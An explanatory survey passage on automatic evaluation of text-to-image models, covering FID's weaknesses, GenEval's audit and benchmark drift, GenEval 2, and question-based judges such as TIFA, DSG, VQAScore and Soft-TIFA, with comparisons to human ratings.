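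*M3-Score* (2026), a paper on medical images, reports that CMMD's inventors found FID could contradict human raters, miss gradual improvements in a picture and even improve when they distorted the images, while CMMD behaved consistently. CMMD also needs fewer images than FID and benefits from CLIP's training, which covered far more subjects than Inception's did. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) puts CLIP's training set at 400 million captioned images.

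Xu and colleagues' results for 12 generators show how much the change can matter. RAR-XXL matched a second set of real photographs on FID but came second to last on CMMD, about 150 times as far from the reference as those photographs were. The photographs came first on CMMD by a wide margin, as real images should.

A second proposal keeps the Fréchet distance but replaces Inception with DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels or captions. Xu and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found features from image classifiers agreed poorly with human judgement and recommended networks such as DINOv2. Changing the network fixes the features, but the distance still assumes that they follow a bell curve. Chen produced the same kind of error with features from DINO, an earlier network of this type.

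A score based on a new network is less independent when the generator being scored uses the same network. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) tested a method on three generators, including SeFi-Image, which generates images in a space based on DINOv2 features. The method had the best DINOv2 distance in all nine settings and the best CMMD in eight. The exception was SeFi-Image on COCO, where two rival methods scored 0.559 and 0.579 against its 0.602. The researchers regard CMMD as the more independent measure for SeFi-Image. CMMD uses CLIP embeddings, so it would be the less independent measure for DALL-E 2, which generates images from them.

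### What FID hides

Chen showed that FID can rate images that look like noise above real photographs. He started with 512 small images of random noise and had a program adjust them until the mean and covariance of their Inception features matched those of 512 ImageNet photographs. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while a different set of 512 real photographs scored 58.6.

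The photographs did worse because of sampling error, which is severe with so few images. They differed from the reference set by chance, while the program had fitted the noise to that exact set. But small samples are only part of the explanation. Chen also built an artificial set of features with the right mean and covariance but two separate clusters. With features equivalent to 2,500 images, this set had an FID of 0.003, compared with 19.5 for real images. He also proved that for nearly any reference set of images, there is a different distribution with an FID of exactly 0.

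No ordinary generator would produce such noise by accident. The result is more relevant to developers who tune their models to improve FID, because it proves that the score can fall while the pictures get worse. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, describe a less dramatic case from practice. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* found that choosing a setting to minimise FID could give the worst pictures according to ImageReward, a program trained to predict human preferences.

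To find out why, Lee and Pak generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using between 15 and 50 denoising steps, and compared them with six reference collections. More steps generally gave better pictures, as measured by ImageReward. FID also improved against two collections of faces, but it got worse against COCO, ImageNet and Flickr30K.

Their explanation is that images in the face collections are similar and lie close together in feature space, while COCO is spread out over many subjects. On a spread-out collection, FID depends more on how much of the real variety the model covers. Extra steps made the pictures better but also reduced this coverage. On COCO, coverage accounted for 83% of the variation in FID and the quality of individual pictures for 68%. On one face collection, coverage accounted for 0.1% and quality for 95%.

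The basic finding matters because COCO was the standard test for text-to-image models. The explanation is less secure, since it relies on only six collections with eight settings each, and two of the collections contain only faces. COCO is also slightly more concentrated than MJHQ-30K, a set of Midjourney pictures, by both of Lee and Pak's measures, yet FID behaved worse on COCO. They also used a program's preferences instead of asking people. Still, they found the same dependence on the collection with KID and DINOv2 features, so replacing Inception or the Fréchet distance probably won't remove it.

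Another approach is to report diversity separately. Chen's own measure, ZID, has a sign as well as a size, so it can distinguish images that are too alike from images that are too varied. In his tests it correctly detected the loss of variety at high guidance weights. *CADMA* (2026) measures how much of the real variety a model covers. Older coverage measures count a real image as covered if any generated image is close to it, so one generated image of a dog could cover ten similar photographs. CADMA pairs each generated image with at most one real image, so it would count only one of the ten as covered. In controlled tests where the correct coverage was known, its average error was 0.027, against 0.209 for an older measure.

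### When FID is still useful

FID is most useful for large differences between versions of one model, when the reference images, sample size and processing all stay the same. *Make-A-Scene* provides a good test because its developers added features one at a time and measured both FID and human preference after each:

| Added to the model | Change in FID | Raters who preferred the new version on photorealism |
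|---|---|---|
| Scene layouts | 18.01 → 19.16 | 65.3% |
| Special treatment of faces | 19.16 → 14.45 | 59.8% |
| Classifier-free guidance | 14.45 → 7.55 | 66.8% |
| Special treatment of objects, larger images | 7.55 → 8.70 | 53.5% |

Raters preferred the new version every time. FID improved by several points at two of the steps but worsened by 1.15 at the other two. A developer who rejected every change that raised FID would have lost scene layouts, one of the most popular improvements. These results suggest that the drop from DALL-E's 28 to Imagen's 7.27 is good evidence of progress, while the three-point difference between DALL-E 2 and Imagen is weaker evidence, particularly since different teams produced the two figures.

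FID can also detect a loss of variety that raters miss when they see one picture at a time. Ramesh and colleagues found that raising the guidance weight worsened DALL-E 2's FID much less than GLIDE's, and raters who compared grids of pictures also found DALL-E 2 more diverse. Lee and Pak also consider FID a reasonable guide to quality for specialised generators, such as those that draw only faces.

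COCO's training photographs have an FID of 2.47, so a model that simply copied them would easily beat Imagen. *M3-Score* therefore treats memorisation as a separate measurement, and anyone who reports a very low FID should also search the training data for near-copies of the generated images.

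## Checking objects, counts and positions with detectors

An object detector can, at least in principle, show whether a picture has three dogs or four, which a CLIP score doesn't. The detector draws a labelled box around each thing it recognises, so a program can count dogs by counting the boxes labelled "dog". *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses this idea to test composition automatically, and it became one of the most widely quoted scores for text-to-image models.

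### One prompt through GenEval

GenEval has 553 prompts, made by a program that filled six sentence templates with random objects, colours, numbers and positions. The objects all come from the 80 kinds labelled in COCO. The table compares the best scores from 2023 with those of Qwen-Image, an open model from 2025, as listed in *PixelUMM* (2026).

| Category | Prompts | Example | Best score, 2023 | Qwen-Image |
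|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | "a photo of a dining table" | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Two objects | 99 | "a photo of a book and a laptop" | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Counting | 80 | "a photo of two backpacks" | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Colours | 94 | "a photo of a red bicycle" | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Position | 100 | "a photo of a dog right of a teddy bear" | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Attribute binding | 100 | "a photo of a green bus and a purple microwave" | 0.35 | 0.77 |

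For the bus and the microwave, the model makes four pictures, and a program checks each one. A detector called Mask2Former, trained on COCO photographs, outlines every object it finds and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. The program ignores any object that scores below 0.3. The picture fails unless a bus and a microwave both remain.

Otherwise the program cuts out the bus, paints everything outside its outline grey, and has CLIP choose the best-fitting of ten colours. It then does the same with the microwave. The picture passes only if CLIP chooses green for the bus and purple for the microwave. Giving CLIP one object at a time avoids its trouble with matching colours to objects.

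Position depends on the centres of the boxes. The dog counts as right of the teddy bear if

$$x_{\text{dog}} > x_{\text{bear}} + 0.1\,(w_{\text{dog}} + w_{\text{bear}})$$

where $x$ is the horizontal centre of a box and $w$ its width. If the dog is 300 pixels wide and the bear 200, the dog's centre has to be more than 50 pixels to the right of the bear's.

For counting, the program raises the confidence threshold to 0.9, because the detector tends to produce too many boxes when several objects of one kind appear together. The other categories have no upper limit on the number of objects, so an image of three books and two laptops passes for the prompt "a book and a laptop". A model's overall score is the average of its pass rates in the six categories.

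T2I-CompBench, also from 2023, has a similar design but is broader. According to Wang and colleagues, its expanded version, T2I-CompBench++, has 2,400 prompts in eight categories, including shape, texture and depth. It also relies on specialised models for scoring, such as object detectors and models that match images with text. Some of its prompts were written by a language model, and these can be impossible to check. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) quotes one that begins "The rich, complex flavors of the aged wine tantalized the palate".

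### How well GenEval matched people in 2023

Ghosh and colleagues collected five ratings for each of 1,200 pictures. The pictures came in equal numbers from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model called IF-XL, and an image search. GenEval's results matched the raters' judgments 83% of the time, while two raters matched each other 88% of the time. On the 860 pictures where all five raters agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time.

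A CLIP score with a pass mark tuned separately for each category matched raters nearly as often as GenEval overall, at 80%. GenEval's advantage was in harder categories such as counting, where it matched raters 82% of the time, compared with 73% for the best version of CLIP.

A scorer can match human raters 83% of the time and still have a consistent bias, and the original paper contains signs of one. Raters passed 72% of IF-XL's pictures, but its GenEval score was 61%. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the figures were 57% and 50%. The human figures probably cover only the 100 or so prompts in the rating study, so they aren't strictly comparable with scores on all 553, but the scorer may have been too strict from the start.

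### The 2025 audit

Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight models released between 2022 and 2025. Each model generated one picture for each of 553 prompts, and the six models whose training had included prompt rewriting generated a second set from rewritten prompts. Three people judged each picture in the 14 sets, giving 23,226 annotations. They rated whether the picture matched the prompt separately from whether the objects were well formed, so that malformed objects would not lower the alignment score. The majority answer decided each verdict, and 85.1% of the verdicts were unanimous.

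| Model | Human | Automatic | Gap | Human, rewritten | Automatic, rewritten | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | −2.4 | – | – | – |
| SDXL | 56.6 | 53.5 | 3.1 | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 75.2 | 69.8 | 5.4 | 85.9 | 79.2 | 6.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 77.0 | 69.6 | 7.4 | 92.8 | 82.5 | 10.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | 10.1 | 95.3 | 79.6 | 15.7 |
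| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 | 8.9 | 95.1 | 86.1 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | 11.0 | 94.8 | 87.2 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | 17.7 | 96.7 | 82.1 | 14.6 |

For the two oldest models, the gap between GenEval's failure rate and people's is about 3 points or less. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (nicknamed Nano Banana), it is 17.7 points. GenEval failed about 24.6% of that model's pictures and people failed 6.9%, so even if GenEval failed every picture that people rejected, at least 72% of its failures were false alarms.

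The errors also change the ranking. Without rewriting, Gemini scores below Bagel and Qwen-Image on the automatic metric, but people rate it more than 5 points above Bagel and roughly level with Qwen-Image. Developers often announce GenEval gains of 2 or 3 points, much smaller than the error.

With rewriting, the human scores of the four newest models lie between 94.8 and 96.7. The test is saturated, and had been for more than a year, because FLUX.1-dev came out in August 2024. The automatic scores hid this because they still appeared to leave room for improvement. *Mage-Flow* (2026) lists scores between 0.82 and 0.87 for eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and Google's Nano Banana Pro. A reader could easily mistake these scores for steady progress towards 1.

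### Why the gap grew

GenEval's detector can mislabel objects that a model has drawn correctly. When Kamath and colleagues ran the prompt for a dining table, Stable Diffusion 2.1's picture passed, and the detector recognised the table with a confidence of 0.91. Bagel also drew a table, but the detector labelled it a bench with a confidence of 0.86, and GenEval reported that there was no dining table. Dining tables in COCO are usually seen from above, with people or chairs around them. Bagel also drew a toothbrush hovering above a bus, as another prompt required, and the detector labelled it a bird. COCO's toothbrushes are mostly in bathrooms or in people's hands, while things in its skies are often birds.

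Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. The pictures have changed since 2023, but the detector still expects them to look like COCO.

Some of the gap would have appeared even if the detector had been equally good at judging pictures from old and new models. Suppose a scorer always fails 12% of correct pictures and passes 10% of incorrect ones. For a model that is right 42.5% of the time, like Stable Diffusion 2.1, these errors nearly cancel out and the automatic score is 43.2. For a model that is right 92.4% of the time, like Qwen-Image, there are few incorrect pictures to pass by mistake, so the score is only 82.1. The gap between the model's true accuracy and its automatic score grows from about −1 to 10 points because the newer model is right more often.

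I chose those two error rates to fit, but they reproduce the gap to within two points for six of the eight models without rewriting.

 

The exceptions are FLUX.1-dev and Gemini, whose gaps are 4 and 7 points larger than this calculation predicts. The unfamiliar look of newer pictures probably affects these two models most.

Position prompts may add to the problem. The annotators accepted a couch as "below" a cup in an overhead view, and a backpack behind and to the left of a sandwich as "left of" it. GenEval compares only two-dimensional bounding boxes, so it can fail an image of a suitcase under a table because the boxes overlap too much. This mattered little in 2023, when the best model passed 15% of position prompts, but it matters more now that models usually get positions right.

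### What prompt rewriting does to a score

The rewritten prompts in the audit came from Bagel's developers. "A photo of two backpacks" becomes a paragraph describing a black backpack and a navy one side by side on a wooden floor, so the image model no longer has to interpret the word "two". The scorer still checks the picture against the original prompt.

Rewriting prompts raised FLUX.1-dev's human score from 73.1 to 95.3 but Gemini's only from 93.1 to 96.7. It also narrowed the gaps between the four newest models from as much as 20 points to less than 2. A table that mixes scores with and without rewriting can therefore mislead. *Let Vision-Language Models Generate Images through Their Representations* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) lists FLUX.1-dev at 0.82 and Stable Diffusion 3 medium at 0.74, and marks the first score as using rewritten prompts. In the audit, FLUX.1-dev's automatic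 score without rewriting was 7 points below Stable Diffusion 3 medium's.

Rewriting prompts can also do harm. In *GEMS*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that it raised the small model Z-Image-Turbo's score on GenEval 2, the successor to GenEval, from 31.0 to 39.7, but cut its score on a test of long English text in pictures from 0.912 to 0.571. A rewriter that paraphrases freely can lose the exact words meant for a sign.

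### GenEval 2

Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2 to be harder without testing anything unusual. Its 800 prompts combine 40 objects, half from outside COCO, with 18 colours, materials and patterns, nine relations, and counts from two to seven. Each prompt has between 3 and 10 atoms, with 100 prompts for each number of atoms. They range from "Two metal toys", which has three atoms, to "Seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants", which has ten.

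People checked each atom in 400 pictures per model in each condition. A prompt counts as correct only if every atom is correct.

| Model | Atoms correct | Atoms correct, rewritten | Prompts fully correct | Prompts fully correct, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 33.7% | – | 2.5% | – |
| FLUX.1-dev | 67.0% | 80.4% | 15.3% | 29.5% |
| Bagel | 71.7% | 76.8% | 16.0% | 22.3% |
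| Qwen-Image | 82.0% | 85.3% | 26.8% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4% | 84.4% | 31.0% | 32.3% |

With 400 pictures, the margin of error on the best prompt score is about 5 points, so Qwen-Image's lead over Gemini with rewriting may be due to chance. Only one person judged each picture, but this is less of a concern because all three annotators in a pilot agreed on 91% of the items.

Models rarely left out an object. Across the four newest models, tested without prompt rewriting, people marked an average of 95% of objects and 80% of attributes correct, but only 65% of verbs such as "chasing", 63% of counts and 55% of positions. The weak points differed by model. Gemini got 87% of verbs and 70% of counts right, while Qwen-Image's lowest score was for positions, at 60%.

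### Getting every atom right at once

A prompt score of 35.8% sounds like a poor result for a model that gets 85.3% of atoms right, but most of the difference is arithmetic. If atoms failed independently, a prompt with $n$ atoms would be fully correct with probability $0.853^n$. That is 62% for three atoms and 20% for ten. The average over the eight lengths is

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{n=3}^{10} 0.853^n \approx 0.38$$

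so about 38% of prompts would be fully correct, close to the 35.8% that people found.

Independence works less well for long prompts. This table makes the same calculation for Gemini without rewriting, using its atom score of 84.4%:

| Atoms in prompt | Expected if independent | Found by annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 58% |
| 4 | 51% | 58% |
| 5 | 43% | 42% |
| 6 | 36% | 36% |
| 7 | 31% | 18% |
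| 8 | 26% | 20% |
| 9 | 22% | 12% |
| 10 | 18% | 4% |

Each row covers only 50 pictures, so a difference of a few points means little. But at ten atoms only two of the 50 pictures were correct, when nine would be expected if the atoms were independent, and that gap is hard to attribute to chance. Longer prompts contain more counts and relations, which are the atoms that models get wrong most often, and the extra objects may also interfere with each other.

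The test could also saturate quickly. If failures were independent, a model that got 95% of atoms right would complete about 72% of prompts, and one that got 99% right would complete about 94%.

### Scores in 2026

Papers from 2026 mostly report GenEval 2's automatic prompt score, which is computed by Soft-TIFA, a method that queries a vision-language model about each atom in the prompt. Soft-TIFA tends to give higher scores for whole prompts than people do. It gives Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 44.6, while annotators give it 31.0.

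The highest scores come from agent systems, in which a language model controls an image generator. In He and colleagues' version, one component turns the prompt into a list of yes-or-no requirements, a vision-language model checks the picture against them, and another component revises the prompt for a new attempt. The system stops when the picture meets every requirement or after five rounds, and it keeps the picture that met the most. *EvoGen-Harness* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also lets the system revise its own tools, procedures and memory.

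| System | Automatic prompt score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 21.2 | Luo and colleagues |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 31.0 | He and colleagues |
| Qwen-Image | 33.8 | He and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 44.6 | He and colleagues |
| Z-Image-Turbo with agent system | 63.5 | He and colleagues |
| Qwen-Image-2512 with agent system | 70.4 | He and colleagues |
| EvoGen-Harness | 70.9 | Luo and colleagues |

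Z-Image-Turbo with the agent system also beat Google's newer Nano Banana 2. *COMFYCLAW* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) got a similar score, 62.0, from the same image model with a different agent system. None of the three papers compares its system on GenEval 2 with GPT Image 2 or its successors, the OpenAI models near the top of the arena boards.

An agent system's score isn't comparable with the score of a model that gets one attempt. He and colleagues acknowledge that their loop works partly because it gets several tries. Revising the prompt also helps, since a plain search with five parallel tries reached only 43.5. The system's checklist is also very similar to the scorer's. If the system's vision-language model makes the same mistakes as the scorer's, the loop will tend to keep pictures that both wrongly accept.

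EvoGen-Harness got 91% of counts right by the automatic measure, compared with 69% for the best plain model in the same table. But it got only 64% of positions and 39% of verbs right, both below Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The verb figures probably understate every model's accuracy. In the GenEval 2 study, the four newest models averaged 31.4 on verbs when scored automatically and 65.0 when scored by people.

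Some published GenEval 2 figures use a different scale. *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026) lists Stable Diffusion 3.5 large at 67.8, which is also the model's human atom score in the original study. That figure would put the model near the best agent systems, but its human prompt score in the original study was 14.3.

### Training on the test's own checks

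An automatic scorer can also help train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several pictures for a prompt, the scorer rates them, and training makes pictures like the higher-scoring ones more likely. GenEval suits this well because its prompts come from templates, so developers can generate thousands more.

Some models now score higher on GenEval than the audit would suggest. Codesota, a website that tracks benchmark results, has an unverified entry of 0.91 for a model named BLIP3o-NEXT-GRPO-GenEval. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method, so the name suggests that GenEval supplied the reward. *TorchUMM* (2026) ran many models under the same conditions, and the smallest, Ovis-U1, had the top score of 90. *RAISE* (2026) reached 0.94 without further training by checking and revising its pictures as it went.

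In the audit, people judged four models' images correct about 95% of the time, while the models' automatic scores were between 79.6 and 87.2. A score of 0.91 or 0.94 therefore probably reflects both better composition and images that are easier for the detector to recognize. A model could gain several points by drawing dining tables from above with chairs around them, without being any better for users.

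In Luo and colleagues' results, Flow-GRPO, an image model tuned with reinforcement learning, scored highest of six plain image models on 2D spatial relations in T2I-CompBench++, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. It came fourth on GenEval 2's position test, which a vision-language model judges, 18 points behind Gemini. A model tuned to satisfy a detector would show this pattern, though the two tests also use different prompts.

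Replacing the detector with a vision-language model creates other problems. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained image models on half of GenEval 2's prompts, using a vision-language model as critic, and tested them on the other half. When a picture for the prompt "four brown monkeys" showed only three, the critic wrote a fuller prompt that corrected the number but also put the monkeys on a mossy log at sunset. Image models trained on such prompts learned to add such scenery. When the researchers told the critic to favour sunsets, the share of Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium's pictures with a sunset rose from 2.2% to over 80%.

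Their own method has the critic write the same scene twice, once with four monkeys and once with three, and trains the model only on the difference. This kept sunsets below 4% and raised the automatic score on the unseen half of the prompts by 11 points for two of the three models they tried. Both halves use the same 40 objects and the same templates, so the gain shows only that the models could handle new combinations of them. The researchers needed a separate check to find the sunsets, because a picture of four brown monkeys at sunset satisfies every atom.

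## Asking a vision-language model about the image

GenEval's detector recognises only the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO, so it can't check whether a dog is wet or a sky is stormy. A vision-language model can answer questions about either, and since 2023 alignment tests have increasingly used one as the judge. The tests differ in their questions and in how they convert the model's answers into a score.

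### TIFA: counting right answers

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, had a language model, GPT-3, pick out the elements of a prompt and write two questions about each, with answer choices and the expected answer. For "A photo of three dogs", the element "three" gives "are there three dogs?" (yes) and "how many dogs are there?" (3). A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the program drops any question on which the two disagree. The judge then answers the rest from the picture. The score is the share of its answers that match:

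$$\text{TIFA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{a}_i = a_i]$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $a_i$ is the expected answer, $\hat{a}_i$ is the judge's answer, and the bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

The published suite has 4,081 prompts, about half of them COCO captions, and 25,829 questions. To compare the score with human opinion, Hu and colleagues had people rate how well 800 pictures matched their prompts, from 1 to 5. The Spearman correlation with these ratings was 0.60 for TIFA and 0.33 for CLIPScore, where 1 means that the score and the ratings put the pictures in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. TIFA also shows which element of the prompt is wrong in a picture, which a single similarity score can't do.

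The vision-language model also makes mistakes. People answered 1,029 of the questions, and the best of five vision-language models matched their answers 84.5% of the time. When that model's answer counted against an image, the image was actually wrong in more than three quarters of cases. That is fairly reassuring, but it doesn't show how often the model misses an error in the image.

### DSG: skipping questions that make no sense

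Hu and colleagues told their raters that if an object is missing, so are its colour and everything else about it, but the TIFA score has no such rule. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that the vision-language model would often answer that a picture contained no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle was blue. Cho, Hu and colleagues also checked TIFA's questions for 30 prompts by hand and found that only 65% were unique, so some details counted twice.

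Their method, DSG, starts with a language model that breaks the prompt into atoms. It writes one yes-or-no question for each atom and records which questions depend on which. If the judge answers "no" to "is there a motorcycle?", the program skips the question about its colour, and in the usual implementation a skipped question scores 0. With $a_i$ equal to 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the score is

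$$\text{DSG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \prod_{j \in A(i)} a_j$$

where $A(i)$ is the set of questions that question $i$ depends on.

For the prompt "a blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors", a model might generate a picture of a blue bicycle by such doors. The judge correctly outputs "no" for the motorcycle, but "yes" for the questions about blue, the doors, the chipped paint and being parked by the doors. Simple counting gives 4/5, or 0.80. Under DSG, the colour and position questions depend on the motorcycle question, so they also score 0 and the total is 2/5, or 0.40.

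In the same hand check, 97.5% of DSG's questions were unique. DSG agreed with human ratings better than TIFA did with some judges, but not all. With Google's PaLI as the judge, the Spearman correlation was 0.57 for DSG's questions and 0.43 for TIFA's. With InstructBLIP, it was 0.44 for DSG's and 0.46 for TIFA's. For TIFA with mPLUG-large as the judge, Cho and colleagues got 0.35, although Hu and colleagues had reported 0.60 with a judge of the same name, the same 160 prompts and the same five image models. These correlations evidently depend on details of the set-up that are easy to overlook.

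Cho and colleagues also had people answer the DSG questions for pictures from three image models. The figures are average scores out of 100:

| Image model | PaLI, all prompts | People, all prompts | PaLI, counting | People, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 80.5 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 48.0 |
| A version of Imagen | 83.9 | 66.2 | 72.1 | 47.0 |
| A version of Muse | 83.4 | 63.1 | 72.5 | 45.2 |

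Over all the prompts, PaLI ranked the models in the same order as people did, but its scores were 18 to 21 points higher than theirs. On the counting prompts, its ranking was the reverse of theirs, though the differences between models were small. PaLI did worst on writing inside pictures, where it matched people on only 14% of questions because it almost always answered "yes" when an image contained any text. Questions such as whether a city is "highly detailed" posed a different problem because people disagreed with each other about the answers.

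### VQAScore: one question about the whole prompt

Splitting up a prompt can lose information about how its parts belong together. For "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", DSG produced the question "is the someone talking on the phone?", which leaves it unclear which of the two people the judge should look at. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, dropped the splitting altogether. Their judge gets a single question, "Does this figure show '{prompt}'? Please answer yes or no." The score is the probability it gives to "Yes":

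$$\text{VQAScore} = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid \text{image}, \text{question})$$

A vision-language model computes a probability for every possible next word before it produces one, so a program can use the probability of "Yes" as an image's score. Two images that would both get the answer "Yes" can then have different scores, such as 0.95 and 0.60. This helps when a model answers "Yes" too often. LLaVA-1.5, an open model, answered "Yes" to 80% of a set of DSG questions whose correct answer was "No". The score still ranks images correctly if the probability of "Yes" is lower for images that don't match the prompt than for those that do.

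The difference is clearest on Winoground, a test in which each item has two pictures and two captions made from the same words in a different order. A method solves an item if its scores match every picture and caption correctly. With LLaVA-1.5 as the judge, TIFA and DSG each solved 15.5% of items, slightly below the 16.7% expected from guessing, while VQAScore solved 29.8%. VQAScore solved 46.0% with a judge that Lin and colleagues trained, compared with 85.5% for people.

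### The ratings behind VQAScore

Lin and colleagues found the prompts in earlier suites too simple to test such a score, so they collected 1,600 new ones from graphic designers. About half involve only objects, scenes, attributes and relations, while the rest add counting, comparison, negation or similar demands. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) describes the full collection, which includes 38,400 ratings of images and videos on a five-point scale. Agreement between raters on the images was high for this field, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72. DALL-E 3, the best model tested, averaged 4.3 on the simpler half and 3.4 on the harder half.

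On these ratings, VQAScore was clearly the best of the ten methods tested, with a pairwise accuracy of 64.1%, compared with 54.6% for DSG and 50.8% for CLIPScore. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of pictures for which the score gives the same result as the raters, whether that is a preference for one picture or a tie. VQAScore's results still differed from the raters' on more than a third of pairs.

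A more practical test of an automatic score is to use it to choose among several pictures for the same prompt. DALL-E 3 made nine pictures for each of 800 prompts, and people rated them all. A picture chosen at random averaged 4.03, and the one people rated highest averaged 4.61. Choosing by VQAScore gave 4.25, which is 38% of the possible gain over random choice. Choosing by CLIPScore gave 4.01, slightly worse than random choice.

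### Soft-TIFA: a probability for every atom

Soft-TIFA, which Kamath and colleagues developed for GenEval 2, combines the separate questions of TIFA with the probabilities of VQAScore. GenEval 2's prompts come from templates, so its questions can too, and no language model has a chance to leave something out. The judge, an open model called Qwen3-VL-8B, gives a probability $p_i$ to the expected answer for each of the $N$ atoms. There are two ways of averaging:

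$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{GM} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{1/N}$$

The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates what share of the atoms are right. The geometric mean (GM) falls sharply if any one probability is low, so Kamath and colleagues use it for whole prompts.

Suppose a prompt has five atoms. The image matches four of them, and the model assigns each of those a probability of 0.95. The image does not match the fifth, and the model assigns it 0.10.

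| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TIFA | 4 right answers out of 5 | 0.80 |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | (4 × 0.95 + 0.10) / 5 | 0.78 |
| Soft-TIFA, geometric mean | (0.95⁴ × 0.10)^(1/5) | 0.61 |
| A strict human | one atom is wrong | 0 |

The geometric mean is closer to the strict verdict than the others, but still far from it. If the judge's probabilities were accurate and the atoms independent, the chance that the whole picture was right would be the product of the five probabilities, 0.08. The geometric mean is the fifth root of that product, 0.61. Taking the root also makes the score more lenient for longer prompts. With the same probabilities, one wrong atom out of three gives 0.45, and one out of ten gives 0.76.

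### Agreement on GenEval 2

Kamath and colleagues compared the methods by AUROC, a measure of how well a score separates right from wrong. Pick one picture at random from those that people judged fully correct and another from those they judged incorrect. AUROC is the probability that the correct one has the higher score, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. All the methods in this table used the same judge:

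| Method | All pictures | From original prompts | From rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TIFA, geometric mean | 94.5 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | 93.0 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| VQAScore | 92.4 | 93.5 | 90.5 |
| TIFA | 91.6 | 91.2 | 91.2 |

With the geometric mean, the score ranks 5.5% of such pairs in the wrong order, compared with 7.6% for VQAScore. VQAScore drops by three points when the image model is given a rewritten prompt, perhaps because the images then contain scenery that the original prompt didn't mention.

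These figures are much higher than the 64.1% on GenAI-Bench, but they measure performance on an easier task. AUROC ignores ties and all pairs of pictures that are both correct or both incorrect. The correct pictures also come mostly from short prompts and strong image models, and the incorrect ones from long prompts and weak models, so a score based only on prompt length would do better than 50%. Prompt length doesn't help a judge choose the best of several pictures for the same prompt.

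### Good order, wrong level

A score can rank pictures well and still poorly estimate how many are correct. The human columns in this table give the percentage of atoms or whole prompts that people judged correct, without prompt rewriting.

| Image model | Atoms, human | Atoms, arithmetic mean | Prompts, human | Prompts, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 33.7 | 40.8 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
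| FLUX.1-dev | 67.0 | 67.1 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0 | 80.8 | 26.8 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4 | 82.8 | 31.0 | 44.6 |

Human and automatic scores agree closely on atoms, except for the oldest model. On whole prompts, the automatic score is always higher than the human score, most of all for Gemini. One reason, shown by the fifth root in the worked example, is that a picture with a single mistake gets 0 from a strict human but can still contribute 0.6 or 0.7 to the automatic average.

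The automatic score's error varies between models, so subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct it. Gemini leads Qwen-Image by 10.8 points on the automatic score, more than double its 4.2-point lead when people check the pictures. People checked only 400 pictures per model, so part of the gap between the two leads may be chance.

### Judges age too

Benchmark drift persists when a vision-language model replaces GenEval's detector. Kamath and colleagues tested VQAScore with three generations of Qwen as the judge, from August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. Each distinguished correct images from incorrect ones well when the image model was older than the judge, and less well when it was newer. The drop was smaller with Soft-TIFA. The researchers suggest this is because a question about one atom is less sensitive to unfamiliar image styles, but acknowledge that Soft-TIFA could drift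 in the same way over a longer period.

Newer image models also make fewer and subtler mistakes, which would be harder for any judge to catch, so age may not explain the whole drop. Either way, a judge that agreed with people on images from older models needs checking again on images from newer ones.

Another problem with a closed judge is that its owner can change it without notice. Several recent benchmarks, including WISE and TIIF-Bench, rely on GPT-4o. Kamath and colleagues point out that its results are hard to reproduce and that OpenAI could withdraw the model, as it briefly did in ChatGPT in August 2025. They recommend strong open models, whose files anyone can keep. Using one did not reduce accuracy on GenEval 2, where VQAScore had an AUROC of 91.2 with GPT-4o and 92.4 with the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. Hu and colleagues had a similar worry about GPT-3 in 2023 and released an open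 model that writes TIFA's questions.

### Training a special judge

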